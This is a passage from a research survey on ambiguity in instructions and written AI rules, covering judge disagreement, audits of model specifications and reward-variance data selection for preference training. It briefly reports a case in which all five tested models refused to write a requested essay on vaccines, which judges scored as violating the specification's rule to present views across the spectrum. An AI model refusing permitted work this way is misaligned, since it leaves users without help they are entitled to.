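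Hou and colleagues also varied the worked examples in the prompt instead of the clarifications. On AmbigQA, the answers then differed by the same average amount (0.13) for ambiguous and clear questions, and the AUROC was 53.6%. This suggests that changing the input at random won't reveal ambiguity, though it wasn't a matched control because the two kinds of change weren't equally large. In another test, they clarified the ambiguous inputs and measured them again, and the estimated ambiguity fell substantially.

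The task is still hard for newer models. When Nahum and colleagues applied the method to AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 72.0%, almost the same as in 2023, although the two tests used different setups. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B scored about 64%. Using a smaller model to answer the same clarifications lowered the score by up to 4.2 points on this dataset. The questions were just as ambiguous, so the method was partly measuring the answering model's knowledge.

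Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. A model writes clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and estimates how likely each meaning is. The entropy of these probabilities measures the ambiguity. This method averaged 63.3% across three datasets, compared with 60.9% for the better of two methods that use answers, and it needed 4 to 26 times less generated text. This suggests counting an instruction's possible meanings before asking a panel of judges to score a response. But 63.3% is too low to justify discarding instructions automatically.

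*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) extends Hou and colleagues' method to estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the ambiguity, which would help an editor decide what to rewrite. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates randomness in generating the answer from gaps in the model's knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to find the cause of uncertainty from several answers to the unedited question. That would take less computation, but missing knowledge and ambiguity can make answers vary in the same way.

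All these methods study answers, but the same design would work for judges' scores if the judges didn't ignore the clarifications. In Alloula and colleagues' tests, many judges ignored changes to the safety definitions.

### Edits that change the task

An edit can also produce agreement by replacing the task with one that is easier to judge. Suppose an editor changes "Make this report shorter for the board" to "Cut this report to under 300 words." Judges will agree almost perfectly, because they only have to count words. But the new instruction no longer mentions the board, and a model trained on those scores would learn nothing about writing for one.

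*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions that would rule out such an edit, at least for factual questions. A valid clarification must lead to exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. The paper's example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films. Naming the 1967 film is a valid clarification. Asking who voiced Mowgli in that film also leads to one answer, but it is a different question. An experimenter who measured only agreement would count both edits as successes.

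To check clarifications, Tang and colleagues have a model propose an answer to the original question, write a clarification that should lead to that answer, and then answer the clarified question several times. They keep the answer only if the model reliably returns to it. This catches clarifications that are still ambiguous, but it can't guarantee that the first answer was correct. It would also be hard to apply to the board report, which has no short list of correct versions to check against.

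An edit can leave the task unchanged and still impose the editor's opinion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias, which relies on terms that people from different political traditions understand differently, such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". An editor could define objectivity as giving each side equal space, and judges could then apply that rule consistently. People who think objectivity means following the weight of the evidence would still disagree with the scores, and the judges' high agreement would make this objection harder to notice.

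Starting with clear text and degrading it would avoid some of this guesswork, because the experimenters know what the original said. Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by experts and made 720 damaged versions, for example by replacing precise wording with subjective language. Each original served as the control for its damaged versions. The researchers measured properties of the rubrics' content, such as whether simulated experts considered each criterion essential, but not whether judges disagreed more. Scoring responses under the original and damaged versions would show whether vague wording by itself makes judges disagree more.

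The study also suggests why an editor shouldn't rely on reading alone to find unclear text. When Aich and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric or say there was none, it recognised only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound. An editor who made the same mistake would rewrite many clauses that didn't need it, and each rewrite could change the task.

For a user's instruction, the experimenter can at least test more than one reading. If judges agree that the board brief is good under one clarification and agree that it is poor under the other, the original instruction probably left something important open. Because agreement is high in both cases, the developer can't use it to choose between the readings and would have to ask the user.

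## Audits of written rules

A rubric clause affects one kind of task, but developers also write general rules for a model's behaviour. OpenAI publishes a model specification, and Anthropic publishes a constitution. Judges use these documents to score responses in training, so one unclear sentence can affect scores on thousands of unrelated requests. To audit one, researchers apply it to many cases and look for those where models disagree.

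### Finding cases that expose a rule

An auditor needs cases in which two sensible readings of a rule lead to different verdicts. Most cases aren't like this. For example, any judge can see that a soup recipe doesn't break a rule against financial advice. Few people have time to write thousands of useful cases by hand.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated cases from conflicts between values. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had a model write a request for each pair that forced a choice between the two values. Models then wrote variants in which the user already favoured one side. After removing refusals and incomplete texts, the team had more than 410,000 requests. In one, a user about to address a board wants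 a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. A model can't fully comply with this request and also give the company sound advice.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, start from the rules instead. They give GPT-5 two versions of a policy and ask for short scenarios that comply with one version and violate the other. Suppose one version of a campus policy bans speech that celebrates violence against a specific person, and the other bans speech that encourages people to commit violence. A post that praises a past attack on a specific person without calling for another would violate only the first. Similar policies differ mainly in their details, so this method produces cases whose outcome depends on those details.

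Both methods are good at finding unclear rules, but they overestimate how often a rule is unclear in ordinary use. Real conversations are a better sample for estimating that frequency. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT.

### Disagreement among models that answer

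Zhang and colleagues had 12 models answer each request. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a list of seven possible strategies, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and a model matched every response to a strategy. The measure of disagreement is

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

If five models score 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 on one value and 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 on the other, the standard deviations are 1.83 and 0.49, and the disagreement is the larger of the two, 1.83. The team counted 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to score at least three points apart. This measures the spread among different models' responses, so it resembles response variance more than disagreement between judges.

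Zhang and colleagues used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification to link the spread to faults in the specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses. Each judge received the whole specification, a request and a response, and labelled the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if most of the judges labelled it either non-compliant or ambiguous. The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind.

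| Requests | All five responses passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most to the argument because if five quite different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could have complied. Such failures were 4.6 times as common among requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed as in the random sample. In a finer comparison, the rate rose from 0.7% of requests with low disagreement to 9.7% of those with high disagreement.

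However, disagreement was associated with violations of every kind. Among requests with at least one failure, all five responses failed in 4.6% of the random sample and 6.2% of the sample with high disagreement among the OpenAI models, a difference that could be due to chance. Disagreement is therefore a good predictor that some model will break the rules, but less clearly a sign that the rules are faulty. Arguably, varied responses are less likely than similar ones to fail together, so even an equal share in both samples could point to faulty rules. Still, about nine in ten of the requests with the most disagreement had at least one acceptable response.

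Some of the failures come from conflicts in the text. The specification tells models to assume users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher, refusing may violate the first rule and answering may violate the second.

Models can also agree with each other and all violate the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which seems to fit the specification's accuracy requirement. But the specification also instructs models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and the judges counted the refusals as violations. An auditor who looked only at disagreement between models would have missed this conflict.

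When a user asked about homemade weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. All the responses were judged compliant with the specification. The models disagreed because the specification didn't establish which permitted response was best, so a judge would also have no standard for ranking them.

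### Two readings of one rule

The failure rates depend heavily on the rule for combining the judges' verdicts. When a single judge's objection was enough to fail a response, all five responses failed on 49.4% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 9.7% under a majority vote.

Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges, was 0.42. On average, two judges agreed on about 72% of responses, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Dong and colleagues cite a similar figure from *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), in which different models applying the same constitution agreed 73% of the time.

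Claude's greater strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of the responses. Their overall rates imply that Claude alone flagged about 22.5% and o3 alone about 10%. If the only difference were Claude's lower threshold, o3 would have flagged almost no responses that Claude did not.

In one disputed case, a user asked for a full breakdown of "your bank's" method of assessing loan applications, for educational purposes. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's private methods, then gave a simplified example. Claude passed the response because it revealed nothing confidential and served a legitimate educational purpose. o3 failed it under the section on regulated advice because it had no disclaimer and didn't recommend a qualified adviser.

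The verdicts fit two readings of "advice". On a narrow reading, advice tells a particular person what to do, and an explanation of how lenders weigh income against debt is only information. On a broad reading, any detailed guidance about finance counts. But Claude never mentions the section on regulated advice in the published extract of its reasoning, so it may have read the section narrowly or overlooked it.

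Another case is better evidence of different readings. A parent planning to homeschool asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 passed it because it contained no false statements. Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it unreliable. Both judges assessed accuracy but disagreed about whether an omission could violate it. Claude was the stricter judge here, although it had been the more lenient one on the loan.

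Zhang and colleagues write that they verified that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations, not from oversight or error. Their one sentence on this doesn't say how many cases they read or how they told the causes apart. It is weak support, because the people who checked the explanation had also proposed it, and a judge's written reasoning is a poor record of what the judge missed. The reported figures also don't separate out rerun variance. A stronger test would show each judge the passage that the other had cited and ask for a new verdict. If Claude then failed the loan response, oversight would be the likely cause. If it explained why the passage didn't apply, the two judges would be reading the rule differently.

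### Who counts as a reasonable reader

He and colleagues borrow from law the idea that a rule is ambiguous if reasonable interpreters apply it differently. They count an interpretation as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification, and contains no contradictions. Each interpreter decides whether a response complies with the rule, and they measure ambiguity as the entropy of the verdicts. With five interpreters, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

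One audit turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules and built two panels. The first had five open models with no guidance on interpretation. The second had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, which read each rule under 12 strategies adapted from principles that American judges use. For example, the "narrow" strategy keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, and the "broad" strategy follows the rule's purpose.

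On 20 of the 56 rules, the five models gave split verdicts in more than half of the conversations. But the two panels' lists of the five most ambiguous rules had no rules in common. Two rules show how much the panels differed. The last column gives the highest average entropy among the combinations of strategies the team tried.

| Rule: the response must … | Five models: conversations without a unanimous verdict | One model, several strategies: entropy |
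|---|---|---|
| clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 94% | 0.03 bits |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 21% | 0.39 bits |

The equality rule is the most disputed of the 56 on one panel and the most stable on the other. The models may differ in ways that changing the strategy doesn't affect, or Qwen may not have followed the strategies when it applied this rule. Either way, the entropy depends on both the rule and the panel, so a developer who used only one panel would rewrite the wrong rules, judged by the other panel's results.

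The equality rule may also divide the judges because it is irrelevant to most conversations. A soup recipe doesn't "clearly recognise" a right to equality, so it violates a literal reading of the rule, though a sensible reader would say the rule doesn't apply. The judges could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't mark the rule as irrelevant. This would be a flaw in the rule, but a different one from uncertainty about what equality means.

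Dong and colleagues get around the forced choice by asking each rater two questions, whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it, and coding each yes as 1 and each no as 0:

judgment = (permitted + 1 − prohibited) / 2

disagreement = 4 × average judgment × (1 − average judgment)

A rater who says that a policy permits a case and does not prohibit it gives a judgment of 1, and a rater who says that it does neither gives 0.5. If half of the raters give 1 and the other half give 0, the average is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1, the maximum. The disagreement is also 1 if every rater gives 0.5, even though they all agree that the policy neither permits nor prohibits the case. A score of 1 can therefore mean that raters disagree about the policy or that the policy is irrelevant to the case. The law of total variance distinguishes the two situations, because the variance is between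 raters in the first and within raters in the second.

In both studies, the researchers decided who counted as a reader. He et al. admit that they chose their 12 strategies ad hoc, and their three conditions don't limit how many unusual readings a panel may include. Dong et al. had GPT-5 invent 30 people with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning, answer for them. They avoided reasoning partly because it tends to reduce the spread of answers. They point out that their scores are meaningful only for comparing texts under the same cases and raters.

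When a rule will guide training, the people who wrote it and the people it affects seem to have the best claim to be on the panel, but neither group took part in these measurements.

### Revising the rule or fixing the reading

Researchers can lower the entropy either by changing the rule or by telling every judge to interpret it in the same way. He and colleagues tried the second approach on the five rules that their five models had disagreed on most. They gave each model the same interpretive strategy and measured the average entropy again.

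| Subject of the rule | No strategy | Lowest of 12 strategies | Highest of 12 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Most strategies reduced disagreement, but much remained even under the best one, and no strategy was best for every rule. Treating anything a rule omits as deliberately excluded worked best for the rules on equality and human control, and worst for the rule on assumptions about the user.

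Narrowing the set of permitted strategies can raise entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it can't, because fewer readings remain. Entropy also depends on whether the remaining readings agree. If 11 strategies lead to "yes" and one leads to "no", the entropy is 0.41 bits. Keeping only the "no" strategy and one of the others raises it to 1 bit.

Revising the rules produced much larger reductions. The team trained a small model with GRPO to rewrite rules, using the reward

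reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording

Qwen2.5-32B gave the verdicts, using its 12 strategies. The table shows the average entropy on the 5,000 held-out conversations for the best revisions of the five rules this panel had disagreed on most.

| Subject of the rule | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
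| Freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reward and the final test used the same model and strategies, so these figures are weak evidence of how other judges would read the revised rules.

The wording of the revisions raises a more serious doubt, because much of the reduction could come from replacing a duty to speak out with a prohibition that nearly every ordinary response satisfies. The original torture rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision only forbids it to "promote or condone" torture. A soup recipe obviously meets the revised rule, whatever strategy the judge uses, but it is hard to say whether it meets the original. Comparing the share of responses that passed before and after the revision would help settle this.

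Seven people assessed whether each revision substantially changed the rule's meaning. Most thought the torture revision mostly preserved it, though at least one thought the change was significant. The part of the reward that favors similar wording is a poor safeguard because it counts changed characters, and a short word such as "not" can reverse a rule. Without that part, the results could be absurd. Another method, which had a model propose revisions and kept the one with the lowest entropy, turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". As with the rubric edits on SummEval, judges could agree without applying the intended standard.

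### Asking a judge how ambiguous a rule is

Showing a judge the rule and asking how ambiguous it is would take much less work than generating cases and collecting thousands of verdicts. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on 20 campus speech policies that they had written to range from precise bans to platitudes such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth."

To compare the simulated raters with people, the researchers recruited equal numbers of American Republicans, Democrats and independents. Thirty people applied each policy to 20 real controversies, with instructions to act like a referee and set their own opinions aside. The simulated raters' ranking of the policies by disagreement correlated moderately with the people's ranking, at 0.48. With only 20 policies, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.76. Because the cases were real, the test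 supports the simulated raters but not the method of generating cases.

The direct ratings matched the human results much less closely than the simulated verdicts did, whichever of two prompts the models received. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7, and the team averaged their ratings. One prompt defined ambiguity as a lack of clarity and specificity. The other asked the models to imagine concrete cases and predict whether people with different values would agree about them. A model that reads a policy without specific cases may be responding to how vague it sounds, and asking it to imagine cases apparently works less well than having it judge each one.

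A second test separated how a policy sounds from how people apply it. The team wrote ten vague-sounding policies that two groups of simulated raters should still apply the same way, and ten in concrete language with terms that the groups understood differently. The case-based scores ranked all ten vague-sounding policies as less ambiguous than the concrete ones, while the direct ratings produced nearly the reverse order. But the researchers had designed the policies to mislead direct ratings, and each simulated rater's description included how that person would read the contested terms, so the case-based method could hardly have failed. The test shows that direct ratings can be badly wrong, but it doesn't measure how often they are.

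Direct scoring can work when the judge has a good rubric. Dong and colleagues cite *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), in which Hall and Paschal had a language model score the terms of prediction-market contracts against a rubric for clarity. Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and an unclear contract can cause a dispute over who won. On held-out contracts, the scores predicted disputes with an AUROC of about 0.75. Hall and Paschal had to write the rubric specifically for these contracts, but they tested it on disputes that arose in practice, whereas the campus study used verdicts that researchers had asked people to give.

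## Data-selection experiments: using reward variance to pick instructions

Developers can run a practical test like Hall and Paschal's on training data by leaving out the instructions that look unclear and checking whether the model improves. Several teams have tried this. They score several responses to each instruction and use the pattern of scores to keep, drop or rewrite the instruction before training. They use response variance, the spread of scores across responses, so they don't need a panel of judges. The teams disagree about whether high or low variance is better.

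Nearly all of these experiments use DPO, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Most score responses with a reward model, a language model trained to output scores. The main tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, count how often a language model judge prefers the trained model's responses to another model's. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled, meaning they are adjusted for judges' preference for long responses.

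### Filtering on the worst response

The best-known method is Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), which Yu, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *R.I.P* (2025). They hypothesize that low-quality instructions, including unclear, ambiguous and contradictory ones, produce worse responses and also more varied ones, because a model will sometimes misinterpret what the user wanted.

To test this, RIP took 20,000 opening messages from WildChat and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 64 responses to each. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. The highest-scoring one became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. RIP then kept an instruction only if its rejected response was above the median in both reward and length, and the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards was below the median. If these three properties were unrelated, about 2,500 instructions would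 have passed, but 4,538 did, so the filters overlap a good deal.

| Training data | Instructions | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All instructions | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Reward and length filters | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Reward, length and gap filters | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

WildBench is a third set of requests from real users, which a judge scores with the help of checklists. RIP improved all three results while discarding 77% of the data. However, only the gap filter measures variance, and it added less than a point to each score once the other two filters were in place. (It did raise the AlpacaEval 2 win rate without length control by 4.3 points.)

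The gap filter has some effect on its own. Yu and colleagues also trained models with one filter at a time and measured the average reward of their responses to held-out instructions. Training on all the instructions gave 0.1831. Training on the half with the smallest gaps gave 0.1854, and training on the half with the largest gaps gave 0.1799, which is worse than no filter. Filtering only on the rejected response's reward did better than either, with 0.1880 at the best threshold. The two filters are related because a very low reward for the rejected response also widens the gap.

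In some of the method's experiments, the best filter did not use the gap. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with two human-scored responses per instruction, the best filter ignored the scores and kept instructions whose rejected response was long. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 25.2 to 34.6. This finding is useful for data selection, but it is not evidence about variance.

The full filter also improved a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, from 54.3 to 67.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 70.5 to 82.9 on Arena-Hard. The filter worked less well when a prompted judge, Llama 3.1 405B, replaced the reward model, ArmoRM. The judge scored each response ten times from 0 to 10, and the average became the reward. Filtering on these averages raised the smaller model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 40.1 to 44.3, about half the gain with ArmoRM.

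Yu and colleagues tested whether the instructions that RIP removes are harmless and only the pairs made from them are bad. They kept all 20,000 instructions and replaced the worst response with one from the bottom quarter of the scores. The AlpacaEval 2 score hardly changed (48.2), which supports filtering the instructions. But Arena-Hard rose to 40.7 and WildBench to 44.5, roughly half and three-quarters of the gains from RIP, respectively. On those two tests, much of the benefit might be available without discarding any instructions.

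A follow-up from an overlapping team drops variance altogether. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, have a model plan and write new instructions based on existing ones, then score each new instruction by its worst response:

score of an instruction = lowest reward among its responses

Suppose two instructions each have a lowest reward of 0.5, but the highest reward is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. They receive the same score, although the first has a gap of 0.4 between its highest and lowest rewards and the second has none.

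*CoT-Self-Instruct* also replaces the single cut-off for all instructions, which shifted the mix of topics because typical rewards differ between topics. It generates 32 candidates from each pair of examples and keeps the one with the highest score. The shift suggests that a global filter like the original RIP partly selects topics that the reward model scores highly.

Filtering raised the average score across AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with two judges for each, from 46.8 to 50.7 for human instructions but only from 53.9 to 54.7 for model-written ones. On Arena-Hard, filtering the model-written instructions slightly lowered the score under both judges. The team attributes the larger gain on human instructions to their being noisier. The model-written instructions also started from examples that RIP had already filtered, so there may have been fewer bad ones to remove.

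The same filter helped in mathematics. The team had a model write 5,000 reasoning problems with checkable answers, then kept the 2,419 with the highest minimum rewards. Average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science rose from 53.0% to 56.2%. Problems like these are supposed to have one answer, so a low reward probably means a problem is too difficult or has a fault such as a missing condition. The minimum reward is therefore useful even where differing interpretations are unlikely to be the main issue.

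### Low variance among different models

RIP compares many responses from the model about to be trained. For each instruction, *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used five responses from different models, drawn from a pool of 17 open models that included the one to be trained. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9, and *AIR* grouped the instructions by the variance of their five scores into low (up to 1.5), middle (above 1.5 and up to 3) and high (above 3).

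Scores of 9, 9, 8, 8 and 7 have a variance of 0.56 and fall in the low band. Scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 3 have a variance of 4.4 and fall in the high band because of one bad response. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 are also in the low band, though all five responses are poor.

Training on the low band gave the best results, with gains of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard over training on higher-variance instructions. It also beat training on instructions that two language models had rated as top quality, by an average of 2.2 points across the tests.

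*AIR* attributes the gain mainly to the differences between responses, not to the clarity of the instructions. The model has to learn subtle distinctions when all the responses are close in quality, but can learn little more than how to avoid obvious errors when they are far apart. The paper mentions in passing that a lack of specificity is a feature of high-variance data, but it doesn't test whether the low-variance instructions were clearer.

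The bands are also imprecise because each variance is estimated from only five scores, which gives a standard error of about 71% by the formula given earlier for reruns. The judge's mistakes also add to the variance. If its scores were typically off by one point in either direction, those errors alone would add about 1.0, or two-thirds of the low band's limit. Some instructions probably landed in the high band only because they were hard to grade.

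Low variance may partly reflect high scores, since five responses that all score close to 9 can't differ by much. In a separate experiment, *AIR* kept the distribution of score gaps the same and varied the quality of the chosen response. Pairs with a chosen score of 8 or 9 beat pairs with a chosen score of 6 or less by 9.35 points on average, a much larger effect than variance had. This fits the RIP results, where the lowest score also mattered more than the gap.

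However, selecting for low variance seems to help even after selecting for high scores. *AIR* built a dataset of 14,000 pairs in steps, first choosing pairs with moderate gaps and high scores and mixing responses from the trained model with responses from others. The last step, selecting low-variance instructions, raised the average from 44.61 to 45.68. The gain is only about one point, so it would be worth repeating over several training runs.

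### High preference variance in one model

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, reach the opposite conclusion with a different measure. They start by turning the difference between two rewards into the probability that the first response is preferred:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward 1 − reward 2))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 8 gives 99.97%. Preference variance measures how far these probabilities are from 50% across all pairs of responses to one instruction:

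preference variance = average of (p − ½)²

Preference variance is 0 if all the responses have the same reward, and it cannot exceed 0.25. Because the preference probability flattens out near 100%, a reward difference of 8 has little more effect than a difference of 4. Preference variance can therefore rank instructions differently from the other measures, as two invented sets of rewards show.

| Rewards for five responses | Gap | Ordinary variance | Preference variance |
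|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 0 | 8 | 10.2 | 0.10 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 8 | 8.0 | 0.20 |

Both sets have the same gap, and the first has higher ordinary variance. But the second has twice the preference variance, because six of the ten pairs in the first set are ties. A single terrible response can make the gap and the ordinary variance large, while preference variance is high only when many pairs differ.

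The case for high variance comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns little from responses that earn nearly equal rewards, as with GRPO. Guo and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that updates vanish when reward variance is low. They also cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that the variance a reward model produces matters more than its accuracy. If a reward model ranked every response correctly but scored them almost equally, the model trained on those scores would learn slowly.

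Guo and colleagues extend the argument to DPO with a bound:

size of the update ≤ C × (preference variance)^(1/3)

C depends on the length of the responses, the model's sensitivity to changes in its parameters, and a training setting. Dividing the preference variance by eight halves the largest possible update. Because the bound is an upper limit, the model can't learn much from low-variance instructions, but it won't necessarily learn anything useful from high-variance ones. For example, a pair with reversed labels can also cause a large update.

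The bound is also hard to apply at the start of training. It uses the model's implied preferences, which depend on how far the model has moved from its starting point. Before the first update, every preference is therefore 50% and the preference variance is 0 for every instruction. Yet DPO on labelled pairs changes the model at that point, so the bound seems to need a further assumption about the labels. A second theorem replaces the model's own preferences with those of a fixed reward model but adds an error term. Preference variance never exceeds 0.25, so an error term above 0.25 would make that bound uninformative. Given these limits, the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

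In the main experiment, the Skywork reward model scored the responses. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The team then trained models on the half of the instructions with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The table gives the models' AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Model | Instructions | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
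|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest half was best in every row, and also on Arena-Hard in all four cases. But the differences are modest, and the lowest half beat the random half twice on Arena-Hard, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

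In another test, the team trained a model on the tenth of UltraFeedback with the highest preference variance, using the dataset's original labels. It scored 34.3 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.5 for a model trained on the whole dataset. *AIR* reports that GPT-4 made the original labels, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human. The test is still a useful check because the labels didn't come from the reward model that selected the instructions.

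### How far the conflict can be explained

The three studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | RIP | *AIR* | Preference variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per instruction | 64 | 5 | 5 |
| Source of the responses | The model in training | Several different models | One model |
| Measure | Highest minus lowest reward | Variance of scores | Variance of preference probabilities |
| Main source of instructions | WildChat | ShareGPT | UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena |
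| Better for training | Small gap | Low variance | High variance |

The source of the responses could explain much of the difference between the results of *AIR* and those of Guo and colleagues. High variance across responses from several models may only mean that strong models can do the task and weak ones can't. When one model writes all the responses, high variance means that it can do the task some of the time, so it can learn from its better attempts. But RIP also used responses from the model being trained and still did better with small gaps.

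The number of responses may matter for RIP. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected gap between the best and worst of 64 responses is about 4.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for five. The worst of 64 is a rare failure rather than the ordinary weak response expected from five, so a large gap in RIP may identify instructions that occasionally produce a very bad response. Such failures would have little effect on preference variance.

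Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of measure matters. On two other datasets, with three reward models each, selecting instructions for high preference variance beat selecting for large reward gaps all six times, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. In two cases, selecting the largest gaps did worse than selecting the lowest preference variance. So both studies found that choosing the largest gaps is a poor strategy.

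This explanation depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing all the rewards in the earlier example by ten gives a preference variance of 0.014 for the first set and 0.012 for the second, which reverses their order. When rewards differ only slightly, preference variance is roughly an eighth of the ordinary variance, so the two measures rank instructions almost identically. ArmoRM's rewards differ this little, with a median gap of only 0.042 in the RIP experiment. Selecting instructions by preference variance calculated directly from those rewards would therefore give nearly the opposite of RIP's selection.

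Pair selection explains less. It can't be why RIP and the main preference-variance experiment differ, because both paired the best response with the worst. It may contribute to the *AIR* result, where pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points did better than pairs with a gap of 4 or more, by 5.42 points on average. High-variance instructions will tend to supply these wider pairs. But low variance still helped a little in *AIR* after the team had selected for moderate gaps. In RIP, the gap filter still helped when a response from the bottom quarter replaced the worst one, though the held-out reward rose only from 0.1842 to 0.1860.

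The quality of the source probably matters too. WildChat contains many fragments and failed requests, so a wide spread there may often indicate a bad instruction, while in a cleaner collection it may more often indicate a task the model hasn't mastered. But *AIR* obtained consistent results when it repeated its key experiments with instructions from UltraFeedback, the source Guo and colleagues used, so the choice of dataset can't be the full explanation.

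Alternatively, a moderate spread may be best. In *AIR*, pairs with a gap of one point did worse than those with a gap of two or three. In RIP, the quarter of the instructions with the smallest gaps did worse than the half with the smallest gaps (0.1841 and 0.1854), although the quarter also had half as much data. The lowest half in the preference-variance experiment may contain many near-ties, from which a model learns very little.

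A moderate optimum doesn't explain why results conflict at the high end of the range. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did worse when trained on the half of WildChat with the largest gaps than with no filter, but it did better when trained on the UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena instructions with the highest preference variance than with a random half. The studies used different reward models, measures, instructions and numbers of responses, any of which could explain the conflict. Guo and colleagues compared their method with selecting the largest gaps but not with RIP's rule of selecting the smallest. The obvious next experiment would be to run both rules on the same 64 scored responses, with several training runs for each.

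### Rewriting instructions instead of discarding them

A filter loses whatever a weak instruction could have taught if someone had repaired it. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, rewrite such instructions and keep them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model in training writes two responses to the instruction, and ArmoRM scores both.
2. If the lower reward is below 0.13, GPT-4o rates the instruction on seven criteria, including clarity, specificity and completeness, and explains its faults.
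3. GPT-4o rewrites the instruction to correct them.
4. The model writes two new responses, and the process repeats until both rewards reach 0.13 or the instruction has had three rewrites.

The selection rule again uses the lowest reward, not the variance. With only two responses per instruction, it also depends a good deal on luck. If a fifth of the responses to an instruction fall below the threshold, the rule would select that instruction 36% of the time, and a rewrite that had no effect would pass on the next attempt 64% of the time.

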